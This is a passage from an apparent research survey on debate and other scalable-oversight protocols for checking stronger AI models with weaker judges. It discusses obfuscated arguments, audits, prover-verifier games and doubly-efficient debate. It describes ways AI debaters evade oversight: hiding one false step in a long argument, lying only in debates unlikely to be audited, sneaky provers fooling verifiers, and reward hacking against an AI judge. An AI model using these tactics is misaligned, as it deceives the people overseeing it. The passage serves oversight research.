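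The defence is weaker when the steps are reliable. If each of 99 necessary steps has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong at most about once in 10,000 times. Its sensitivity is still 99, because sensitivity is the number of errors that would overturn the conclusion, however unlikely they are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that mathematical proofs are like this. They suggest that debaters could write mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use debate for the fuzzier ones. This suggestion doesn't cover arguments in between, such as a long physical derivation that nobody has formalised but whose steps an expert would get right almost every time.

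The appeal to fuzziness is also hard to reconcile with the theorems, which treat human judgment as an oracle that always gives the same, correct answer to a leaf question. If the judge instead wrongly ruled against a true leaf 1 per cent of the time, an honest Alice would lose about 31 of 3,070 debates with ρ = 4 and d = 5. An Alice who defends a false answer and hides her errors as well as possible would lose about 34. A single loss would no longer prove a lie, and, as with calibration scoring, the judge would need a very large number of judgments to tell the honest Alice from the dishonest one. A limit closer to 2 would ease the problem by raising the guaranteed chance of catching a lie in five rounds to 1 in 32, but it would also rule out every majority of fewer than 98 papers.

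The paper is purely theoretical. It appeared in October 2026, and there seem to be no published replies yet. Its most important open question is how often true answers to difficult questions have arguments sturdy enough to pass. The experiments in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* don't show how often the related assumption holds either, because they used 50 images of handwritten digits that the experimenters had selected to satisfy it.

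## What happens when debaters pay for claims that nobody checks?

Under a sensitivity limit, a debater loses outright if its argument is slightly too fragile. Developers could instead allow long or poorly supported arguments but reward them less, so that training would gradually favour arguments that someone can check.

The effect of penalizing debaters for unchecked claims depends on why nobody checked them. An unverified claim is one that somebody could have checked but didn't. If a debate ends at one leaf of a 1,000-step argument, the other 999 steps are unverified, even if the judge could have checked any one of them in a minute. An unverifiable claim is one that nobody present can check, such as a physicist's feeling that a calculation will turn out messy, or the statement that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.

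A debater can avoid a penalty for an unverified claim by making the claim easy to check, for example by giving a page number or showing the calculation. If the claim can't be verified, the debater can avoid the penalty only by leaving it out, and some true answers depend on such claims.

### A fixed price per claim

The simplest scheme deducts a fixed amount from a debater's score for every unchecked claim. As an illustration not drawn from a published protocol, suppose a win is worth 1 and the deduction is 0.01 per unchecked claim. An honest debater who needs 30 claims loses 0.30 and scores 0.70 after a win, while a dishonest debater who can make a false answer plausible with 10 claims scores 0.90.

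If the judge sides with the honest debater 55 per cent of the time, training without the charge favours honesty, because the true answer earns 0.55 on average and the false one 0.45. With the charge, the true answer earns 0.25 and the false one 0.35, so the honest debater would have to win more than 60 per cent of debates to earn more than the dishonest one. The charge penalises length, so it discourages lies only if they take more claims to defend than the truth does.

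The physics debates of 2020 give little reason to expect honest arguments to be short, since the larger honest argument trees would probably have had more than 60 nodes when complete. If each claim carries a penalty, an honest debater who needs 60 claims against a lie that takes 10 has to win more than 75 per cent of the time to come out ahead.

The charge does little to deter obfuscated arguments, even though they are long, because the debater in a recursive debate writes out only the path that the debate follows. Ten rounds of the logical construction produce 1,024 claims, for which the charge would be 10.24, but the debater states only two claims per round. The judge checks one of these 20 claims, and the debater pays 0.19 for the rest. Charging for the whole tree would deter the obfuscated argument, but it would deter a true argument of the same size just as much.

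A debater can also reduce the penalty by merging several claims into one or skipping steps, which makes the argument harder to check. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found a related pattern in the reasoning that models write before they answer. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They then gave two small models increasingly long opening sections of this reasoning and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer.

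The three models that wrote the most were also the three whose reasoning helped most. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the twelve, wrote more concisely and ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Length doesn't explain the whole result, because the ranking stayed similar after the researchers controlled for it. The study didn't penalize length, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a model under pressure to use fewer claims may drop the ones that a weaker checker needs.

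### Paying to continue the debate

Barnes and Christiano instead charge debaters for choosing where the debate goes next. They introduced these recursion payments to prevent looping. If a random draw decides which debater picks the next branch, a dishonest debater can ask the same question every time it gets to pick, and the debate may never reach a claim that the judge understands.

Under their rule, both debaters say at the end of each round whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If one will, that debater chooses the branch. If both will, one of them is picked at random.

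Barnes and Christiano don't specify the size of the penalty, so suppose each one is 0.02 and a win is again worth 1. A debater who loops 20 times loses 0.40 and gains nothing. An honest debater who can recognise the false branch in each of ten rounds loses at most 0.20 in penalties and wins the debate, for a net gain of at least 0.80.

With an obfuscated argument of 1,024 claims, the same 0.20 pays for ten guesses, which have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at the false claim. The honest debater does better by not paying. The dishonest debater has no reason to pay either, so the debate ends with the argument unrefuted. A true argument of the same size also goes unrefuted, because a dishonest opponent won't pay to search for a flaw that isn't there. Recursion payments therefore save the judge's time, but a debater's refusal to pay is only a sign that it doesn't know where to look for a flaw.

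Payments for unchecked claims also make deep debates expensive. Exposing a false total in the prime-counting debate takes about 100 rounds, so at 0.02 per round the honest objector could pay 2 to win 1. The payment would have to be below 0.01 per round for the objector to come out ahead. An honest defender faces the same cost if the judge can't follow a true claim until the debaters have broken it down many times.

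Recursion payments came up again in 2026 as a remedy for a different problem. The post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes training in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. The critics learned to save their best objection for the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. In a comment, debate researcher Ethan Elasky suggested letting the proposer pay for another round to answer the objection. For free-text debates, he suggested that judges ignore any late objection the critic could have raised earlier. He reported no test of either rule.

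### Quotations the judge can trust

Some claims are so easy to check that developers can have software check all of them. If a debater quotes a document, a program can mark the quotation as verified if it matches the original. The judge can then disregard unmarked quotations, so there is no need to charge debaters for quoting. The 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues did something similar for the debate's own text. A debater could number an earlier passage and refer to it later, and the judge could trust that the number stood for exactly those words.

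Verified quotations became standard in experiments on reading comprehension. In the design Michael (2024) described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. The debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story and may show the judge verified quotations from it. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single speaker argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

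Michael's team hired half of New York University's debate team as debaters. Judges were better calibrated and significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy. A team led by Akbir Khan then got the same result with AI debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a group led by Samuel Arnesen trained a language model to win such debates, which made the judge more accurate.

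A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the text. The software will verify a character's statement that she has never been to Paris even if she is lying. An obfuscated argument could consist of accurate quotations joined by many small inferences, one of them wrong. Verification also favours answers that a short passage can support. Quotations can't easily show that a character never mentions her brother, or that her tone changes gradually over 6,000 words.

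In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examine whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything. They point out that debate's advantage in the reading experiments shrinks if the judge can read the passage, so some of the benefit came from finding evidence, not from checking arguments better. They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer, and the weaker one judged it after hearing either the proposer alone or both the proposer and a critic.

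With three pairs, the critic improved the judge by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. The critic had no measurable effect with the other two pairs. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked far less of the argument once a critic had spoken. It summarised the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference with any pair.

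Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability. Penalties are difficult to apply because a judge who stops checking can't tell which claims deserve them.

### Writing for a weaker checker

Another approach rewards a model directly for solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems whose answers they knew. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores them. Training goes in rounds:

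1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role incorrect ones that the verifier accepts.
3. Both models go back to their starting versions, and the new solutions join the verifier's training examples for the next round.

For comparison, the team trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became highly accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. The helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model, and its solutions stayed about as easy to check. But it was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee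 (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the two provers at 60 and 80 per cent.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find over the rounds of training. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the prover's solutions, the average portion improved while the worst one remained very poor, so a wrong solution had become mostly correct with a local error. Contractors also caught fewer of these errors, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that the contractor study was a pilot with design flaws. GPT-4 could still identify the bad portion, so these weren't obfuscated arguments in the strict sense, but training against a checker had pushed the sneaky prover toward them.

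Training worked when the verifier had used between about 60 and 1,000 times less computing power than the prover, but became unstable when it had used 10,000 times less. A verifier as large as the prover stopped becoming more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

Later work supports the finding that rewarding only correct answers can make reasoning harder to check. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They deleted the final answer from its reasoning and asked another model to infer it, once with the question and once without. If the two inferences matched, the reasoning counted as sufficient. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 kinds of puzzle. When they added rewards for sufficiency and for reasoning that affected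 the answer, both qualities improved and accuracy did not fall.

This reward wouldn't catch an obfuscated argument, though, because the test measures whether the reasoning points clearly to one answer, and an obfuscated argument points clearly to a false answer. Yu and colleagues also used a strong model as the checker, so their result doesn't show that a weaker model could follow the reasoning.

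Kim and Lee reduced the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution for the verifier and must keep the same answer. The translator loses reward if it makes a wrong solution convincing. On a test of 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent. A single prover trained in the older way reached 22.3 per cent.

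The comparison may exaggerate the improvement. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which could explain part of its poor result. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Their accuracy figures also count correct answers whether or not the verifier accepted them. If the solver reaches a correct answer through reasoning that the verifier can't follow however it is worded, the translator can keep the answer but can't get it accepted. The answer would still count towards accuracy, but people relying on the verifier couldn't use it.

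A verifier also needs to keep learning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, reports that when a single model trained on mathematics with rewards from an AI judge, the judge's scores kept rising but the model's real accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced the problem. The researchers could see the decline only because they had the correct answers, which Kirchner's and Kim and Lee's verifiers also need in order to learn.

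### Rare but complete audits

If somebody can occasionally establish the truth, developers can penalize debaters for lies that are caught instead of for claims that nobody checks. As another illustration, suppose that a lie raises a debater's expected score by g before any penalty, and that auditors fully examine a fraction a of all debates and take P points from any debater they catch lying. If an audit always exposes a lie, the penalty for lying averages aP points, so lying lowers the debater's expected score only if aP is greater than g.

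For a gain of 1 and arguments of 1,000 steps, the figures are:

| Share of debates audited | Penalty must exceed | Steps read per debate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

In debates of 1,000 steps, a full audit of one debate in 100 takes as much reading as checking ten random steps in every debate. If each false argument has a single false step, both methods catch 1 per cent of false arguments. If each has 100 false steps, the random checks catch 65 per cent, while the audits still catch only 1 per cent. But a full audit can reveal problems that no single step shows, such as two steps that contradict each other or a case that the debater left out.

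Large penalties also hurt honest debaters who make mistakes. A true argument with 1,000 steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one false step. If auditors punish any false step and aP is just above 1, the honest debater expects to lose about 0.63 of a prize worth 1. Developers can avoid this by punishing only false conclusions, but then the auditors have to answer the original question.

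Auditors can sometimes recognise a false claim without finding the flaw in the argument for it. To settle the iceberg question, an auditor could float ice with an air bubble in a tub and watch the water level. Reading the argument may not be enough, since an auditor with Barnes's knowledge of physics would probably have missed the mistake in the argument from Bernoulli's principle, as she did. If auditors recognise a lie with probability c, the condition becomes acP > g, which no penalty P can satisfy when c is zero.

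The audited debates also have to resemble the unaudited ones. Developers will find it easiest to audit short arguments and questions with known answers. A model that can recognise these could be honest in those debates and lie in the rest, which are never audited. Nobody can check every number in a count of primes among 10^30 numbers, so to enforce a penalty, developers would have to audit smaller counts that the model can't distinguish from the large ones.

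The auditors need a rule for claims they can neither confirm nor refute. If they punish every conclusion they can't confirm, a physicist who reaches a correct conclusion from long experience faces the same expected penalty as a liar and does better to say nothing. Punishing only conclusions they can prove false protects the physicist, but it also protects anyone who lies about something nobody can check.

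## Which forms of argument can debaters always check?

Audits fail when the auditor can't recognise a lie. Another approach is to restrict debaters to arguments that someone present can check. Barnes and Christiano saw two ways to supervise models whose decisions have no small or robust justification. Researchers could find a class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or they could learn to trust what a model has learned from its training data without verifying it case by case. The proposals below look for such a class of arguments, and differ mainly in who looks for the flaw and how much computation that person or model has to do.

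### Writing out the whole argument

The simplest restriction is to have each debater write out its whole argument and the opponent quote the faulty passages. A reader suggested this practical rule to Barnes in 2020, and Barnes agreed with it for arguments short enough to write down.

Requiring a debater to write out every claim works because reading an argument takes about as much effort as writing it. A debater in a recursive debate can leave a thousand claims unwritten, but under this requirement the opponent gets a full list to read. That is manageable for an argument the size of the physics trees, which have a few dozen nodes.

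The rule also stops the dishonest argument about RSA-2048, because the claim that the number has no prime factor below X needs support that the judge can follow. A debater who doesn't know the factors would have to rule out the candidates one at a time, and there are too many to list. The opponent can therefore quote the claim as unsupported.

Debaters limited to polynomial time can write only polynomially long arguments, so this form of debate can answer only questions in MA, the class of questions for which a fast randomised checker can verify a short proof that the answer is yes. The written argument is the proof, and the judge and the honest opponent together are the checker. If the answer is yes, the checker accepts some written argument more than two thirds of the time, and if the answer is no, it accepts any given argument less than a third of the time. Running the check 51 times and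 taking the majority brings either error below 1 per cent.

This limit is only a small disadvantage of full written arguments, because Barnes and Christiano concluded that it applies to any debate between debaters with limited computing power.

The method assumes that the judge recognises a false step once the opponent quotes it. An honest debater must also be able to write a full argument when defending a claim, and to recognise the false step when attacking one. Barnes could not recognise the false step in the Bernoulli debate.

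### Checking steps at random

If the opponent can't be relied on to find the flaw, the judge can check steps at random. Barnes and Christiano would trust random checks when an argument is either small enough for the judge to find a single flaw or robust enough to be correct unless it contains many flaws.

Suppose a share f of the steps is false. Then n random checks miss every false step with probability (1 − f)^n, which is at most e^(−fn).

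| Share of steps that are false | Random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't depend on the argument's length. If a false conclusion requires at least 1 per cent of the steps to be false, 299 checks are enough whether the argument has a thousand steps or a billion. But if a small argument has only one flaw, the judge has to check almost all of it, for example 57 out of 60 steps.

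An honest debater needs only to state true steps, and nobody has to search for a flaw, but the judge must be accurate. A judge who wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true steps would reject about three of 299 steps in a sound argument and about six in an argument where 1 per cent of steps are false. Such a judge would need about 1,600 checks to tell the two arguments apart with 95 per cent reliability.

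*How to Avoid Debate* suggests that developers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against random errors but does little against a debater who chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps. If developers ask one person about each step, a dishonest debater has to misreport one answer in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. If they ask five people about each step and take the majority answer, the debater has to misreport three in 5,000, or 0.06 per cent, which is a smaller share.

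Writing several long, complete derivations doesn't help either. If three derivations have 1,000 steps each and the majority decides, two false steps out of 3,000 can overturn the result. Many short derivations are much more robust. If 99 separate derivations of ten steps each support a conclusion, a dishonest debater has to put a false step in 50 of them. That makes about 5 per cent of the steps false, so 58 random checks are enough. However, short derivations can't always replace a long one.

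### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Random checks make no use of a capable opponent's knowledge. This matters for laws and contracts, where a few words can change what the whole document does. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed them did not realise how much. A random sample of sentences would probably miss the important phrase, but an equally skilled lawyer working for the other side might find it.

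In doubly-efficient debate, this opponent's job is to point to one wrong step in a computation that Alice has written out in full. The name means that an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. Everyone first agrees on a program, which may be a list of instructions in ordinary language, some of them calling for human judgment. Wherever the program asks for a judgment, Alice's record includes her prediction of what a person would say. The judge reads the disputed step and the few earlier entries it depends on, then decides whether the step is correct.

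Alice completes her record before Bob objects, so she can't change an earlier answer to suit his objection. If her result is false, at least one entry doesn't follow from the entries it depends on, and Bob can find it by checking each entry in turn. If her result is correct and honestly recorded, there is no such entry.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves results for several versions of this protocol. In the table, T is the number of steps in the program, S is the amount of memory it uses, l is the length of a question put to a person, and K measures how much the result depends on small changes in people's judgments. The table omits constant factors.

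| Version | Work for an honest debater | Work for the judge | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice states midpoints and Bob picks a half | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Alice writes out the whole record | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| People's judgments are uncertain | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The version with midpoints resembles the 2018 game, but here an honest Bob has enough computing power to run the program himself and see which half is wrong. When the judgments are certain, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol can also handle questions where Alice must find a solution. She writes down the solution and an argument for it, and the agreed program checks both.

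This protocol can handle fragile arguments when judgments are certain. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps fails a strict sensitivity limit, but the protocol settles a dispute about it with one judgment. Obfuscation can't succeed because Bob can evaluate every step himself.

That depends on the strong assumption that both debaters can predict human judgment on every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges that this may attribute too much power to AI systems. During training, the models rely on their own predictions of human judgment, and people answer only the questions the judge asks. Once the models are in use, no person takes part in the debate, and developers accept Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

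Human judgment also sets the standard of correctness. The protocol is meant to reward models as people would if they had unlimited time to check everything, so it reproduces people's mistakes too. If careful readers would wrongly reject ten steps of a correct 1,000-step proof, they would reject the proof, and the debate would reach the same outcome. Whether the results extend to judges who answer some questions incorrectly is an open problem.

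### What changes when people disagree

Many judgments have no single human answer. Readers may disagree about whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, so a program that asks them can reach different results on different occasions. The protocol for uncertain judgments handles each question as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The two numbers are added, and if the sum is 1 or more, 1 is subtracted from it.
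3. The recorded answer is yes if the result is no greater than Alice's probability, and no otherwise. As long as one copy chooses its number at random, the other side can't control the answer.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people and compares the share who say yes with her figure.

In the caffeine review, Alice might say that a study has a three-in-four chance of looking flawed to a human reader. If Bob objects and about three quarters of readers find a flaw, Alice wins.

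Alice can shift every probability by an amount too small for the judge to notice, and over many steps these shifts may change the result. The theorem therefore requires the program to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if the probability of each human judgment changes by at most δ, the probability that the program outputs yes changes by less than Kδ.

K = 3 is enough for a majority vote in which 66 of 99 papers certainly support a claim and the rest certainly don't. If the conclusion requires all 99 papers and every one certainly supports it, K has to be 99. The number of human judgments grows with K², so in the second case asking about every paper would take fewer judgments. In general, the protocol saves judgments only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. Checking a long chain of necessary steps takes few human judgments when every judgment is certain, but many when people disagree.

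The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice wins at least 60 per cent of debates and a dishonest one at most 40 per cent. Holding about 65 debates and taking the majority verdict raises reliability to 95 per cent.

A constant number of human answers can still be very large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million human answers to the disputed question, because the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a more careful analysis might reduce them considerably. But any ordinary poll precise enough to detect an error that small in a closely divided question would need several hundred thousand answers. For uncertain judgments, the result describes how the required work grows and is far from a practical procedure.

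### When the checkable version is too long

T counts steps that a person could judge. A model may reach the same answer in far fewer steps by using shortcuts learned from its training data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some AI reasoning has no human-checkable version. It replies by appealing to the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a standard computer can simulate any computation with only a polynomial slowdown. Since human judgment and the model's reasoning are both computations, a human-checkable version should exist and be at most polynomially longer.

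An argument that is only polynomially longer can still be much too long. If a model needs 1,000 steps and the human-checkable version needs the square of that, Alice has to write a million steps. If it needs the cube, she has to write a billion.

Li and colleagues make the same point about argument trees. If every claim has q sub-claims and the tree has d levels, doubly-efficient debate reduces the human judgments to one, but the debaters still need time on the order of q^d. The sensitivity protocol avoids working through every leaf, but it works only for conclusions that can still hold despite errors.

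An obvious remedy is to expand only the part in dispute. Suppose Alice writes 1,000 steps that a model can judge, and each could be expanded into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. Bob picks one of the original steps to dispute, Alice expands it, and Bob picks a step from the expansion. This way Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million.

This works if the debaters know the answer to each of the original 1,000 steps. But Alice may choose a program whose steps are questions that neither debater can answer, and fill in plausible answers, exactly one of which is false. The argument is then obfuscated again, because the debaters cannot check each step before deciding which one to expand. Bob has to expand every step to find the false one, which again takes a million steps.

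*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of question her argument depends on. Bob writes related questions with a built-in "trapdoor", hidden information that gives him the answer even if such questions are hard in general.

For example, suppose Alice makes claims about the factors of RSA-2048. Bob can test her by multiplying two large primes and asking whether the product has a prime factor below some value. He knows the answer because he chose the primes. If Alice does no better than chance on many such numbers, the judge has good reason to disregard her claims about RSA-2048.

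The test is harder to build for a physics argument. Bob would have to invent problems whose answers he knows and that resemble Alice's sub-claims closely enough to be a fair test. If the problems are too easy, Alice passes even if she can't check her own argument. The proposal works in some cases but isn't yet a general solution.

### Why human judgment has to remain a black box

IP = PSPACE, an older theorem in complexity theory, shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The 2018 debate game uses two debaters to reach the same class, so the theorem seems to make the opponent unnecessary.

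The proof turns logic into arithmetic. If x and y stand for statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas match logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. For x = 3 and y = 5, they give 15 and −7. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if a prover misstates one, the checker will very likely catch the error by testing a random point.

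Nobody can do this with a human judgment. A person can answer a question such as "Does this study have a clear flaw?", which can be encoded as a string of ones and zeros. But a string with a 3 in one position and a 5 in another doesn't correspond to any question, so a person can't judge it. Developers could extend the checker's arithmetic to such strings only if they had a formula for human judgment.

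A result relativises if it still holds when everyone can consult such a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute as claiming that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise, but the 2018 result for debate does, because the debaters only exchange statements and the judge only has to answer ordinary questions about them.

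The requirement that a protocol relativise is a rule of thumb for tasks that people judge. When software checks a formal proof, researchers can read the software's code and use the stronger methods. Relativising also isn't enough to make a protocol safe, since the original debate game relativises and obfuscated arguments can still defeat it.

No single-prover protocol can efficiently verify every computation that queries a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* attributes the proof to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, and explains that the judge has to check every answer from the box if the answers follow no pattern and the result depends on all of them. An efficient single-prover protocol therefore needs answers that follow a pattern or a result that doesn't depend on every answer.

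### One prover and a robust computation

*How to Avoid Debate* calls a computation ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers never changes the result. If a changed answer leads to a different question later, a correct answer to that new question doesn't count as another change.

The most efficient protocol for this case has three stages:

1. The prover runs the whole program and records every question and answer. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from altering an entry later.
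2. The prover uses a standard cryptographic method to show that it has a list with this fingerprint, and that the program reaches the claimed result with the answers on the list. This stage requires no human judgments.
3. The judge chooses 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the judge puts the questions to people. If any answer differs from the list, the judge rejects the result.

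If ε is 1 per cent, the judge asks 200 questions, whether the list has 20,000 entries or 20 million. The result can be false only if more than 1 per cent of the answers are false, so the random checks miss all the false ones at most 13.5 per cent of the time. Asking 300 questions brings that below 5 per cent.

By the theorem, an honest prover with polynomial time can always convince the judge. A cheating prover with polynomial time succeeds at most half the time in one run, and repeating the protocol lowers that chance. A different version works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the number of human judgments it needs grows with the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers.

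An honest prover has to compute the whole record and predict people's answers to every question. The judge rejects after a single mismatch, even though the protocol requires a result that a few wrong answers would not change. A prover that honestly mispredicts 1 per cent of the answers would pass all 200 checks only about 13 per cent of the time. A practical version would have to allow some mismatches, and the judge would then need more questions to tell honest errors from lies.

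*How to Avoid Debate* argues that tasks that depend on human judgment should be robust, for much the same reason that Li and colleagues distrust fragile arguments. This is reasonable for a survey of evidence in which many separate studies point the same way, but it fits badly with the legal contract that the paper uses to introduce the problem, where every passage has to be correct. If one of 2,000 passages contains a harmful clause, 200 random checks find it 10 per cent of the time. An opponent who recognises the clause needs only one judgment to expose it, as in doubly-efficient debate.

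Checking every entry with the same probability also makes the condition stricter than necessary. Suppose a program asks 1,000 questions but its result depends only on the first. One false answer can change the result, so the program isn't even 0.1 per cent robust. Anyone who understands the program would check only the first answer. Li and colleagues' protocol can do this because Bob bases his probabilities on the structure of the argument. They also show that robustness is a special case of their sensitivity condition. Their protocol lets Alice break down claims as the debate proceeds, while the single-prover protocol requires the whole program in advance.

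Needing a program in advance is a serious limitation, because developers must be able to describe how to do the task, even if they lack the resources to do it. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open whether anything similar could work when people don't know how to do the task at all. It also reports no experiments, and it lists as an open question which realistic tasks are robust enough.

### Judgments that follow a polynomial

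The other condition restricts the black box's answers but not how the program uses them. The black box must be a polynomial of low degree over a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. A result is then easy to check even if it depends on every answer.

The prover encodes its questions in one polynomial, G, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. It encodes the answers in another polynomial, F. If the black box is the polynomial O, an honest prover's polynomials satisfy F(z) = O(G(z)) at every point z. The prover commits to both polynomials and shows that the program reaches the claimed result with the answers from F. The judge then picks a random point u, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and queries the black box once to check whether F(u) = O(G(u)).

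One check is enough because a lie about a single answer changes the polynomial almost everywhere. With a million questions and an O of degree 100, a false F can agree with O(G) at no more than 100 million points. In a field with 2^128 elements, the chance that a random point is one of them is about 3 in 10^31. The prover needs only polynomial time, but the check is reliable only if a dishonest prover can't break the cryptography.

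Human judgment can't meet this condition directly. The random point u almost never corresponds to one of the prover's real questions, so G(u) is usually a meaningless string. People can't give the value of a polynomial at such a string, and there is no evidence that their answers to readable questions fit a low-degree polynomial.

A database of recorded human judgments is a better candidate, because developers could turn any finite table of yes-or-no answers into a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the table at every entry. Somebody trustworthy would still have to compute the polynomial's value at a random point, which in general depends on the whole table. The method would also cover only questions that people had already answered, so it would save the judge from looking up many old answers but wouldn't reduce the number of judgments people had to make.

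*How to Avoid Debate* presents the polynomial case as a first step towards black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn. If developers trained such a model to imitate human judges, they would have its code and could apply to it the methods that fail for people. The resulting proof would show what the model's judgments imply, but the developers would still have to ask people whether they agree with those judgments.

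## Which questions are lost when only checkable arguments are allowed?

Barnes and Christiano doubt that every true answer a model knows has a checkable argument. Any that don't are lost when debaters may use only checkable arguments. Their working hypothesis is that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by learning from data and generalising. Debate mainly verifies step-by-step reasoning, so a model can know things that no permitted debate would establish. Conclusions that need every step to be right are also lost. Other true answers are lost because no checkable argument exists, or because the argument is too long to write or the judge has no reason to trust it.

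### Two steps for the model, 10^30 for a person

A model may reach an answer quickly by using concepts that people don't have. In theory, a version that people can judge should exist and be only polynomially longer, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can still be far too long to write down. If n steps of the model's reasoning become n^100 steps in human terms, then two steps become about 10^30, and a computer writing a billion steps per second would need about 40 trillion years to write them. A debate that requires a written argument therefore can't start.

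The exponent of 100 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real one. But large expansions occur even in everyday tasks. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, imagines a blind person who has to label photographs of dogs from written instructions. A sighted person recognises a husky at once. The blind person would have to go through the image pixel by pixel, calculating where the edges are before identifying anything like an ear. In a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a simple edge detector that combines each pixel with its eight neighbours takes nine million multiplications, any one of which the blind person could check. In a subject such as protein folding, where nobody has the equivalent of sight, every human judge is in the blind person's position.

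Expanding only the disputed branch doesn't help if the honest debater can't tell which branch contains the error. The concepts that led the debater to its answer may not help it find the error, because the long version of the argument can have a completely different structure.

### Knowledge that comes from many cases

Some knowledge has no step-by-step justification. Barnes repeated Christiano's example of this, unsupervised translation, in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the 2025 post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving announced that protocol. A model reads large amounts of text in two languages and learns to translate between them without ever seeing a dictionary or a translated sentence.

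Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a foreign word means "harbour" or "market", and the judge knows only English. The model has seen the word in 1,000 sentences, each of which fits "harbour" slightly better and multiplies the odds by 1.01. If the sentences are independent evidence, together they move the model from even odds to about 21,000 to 1 in favour of "harbour". A judge who considered ten of the sentences would reach a probability of 52.5 per cent, and would first have to rely on someone else's translation of the rest of each sentence.

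Even if 100 of the sentences pointed the other way, the odds in favor of this conclusion would still be almost 3,000 to 1. The judge has difficulty because the evidence consists of many tiny pieces, none of which means much alone. An experienced doctor may recognize an unusual scan from similar evidence. If later tests show who was right, the doctor can point to a track record, and 90 correct diagnoses out of 100 are convincing without any explanation. There is no such record for a translation that nobody can check or a decision that people make only once.

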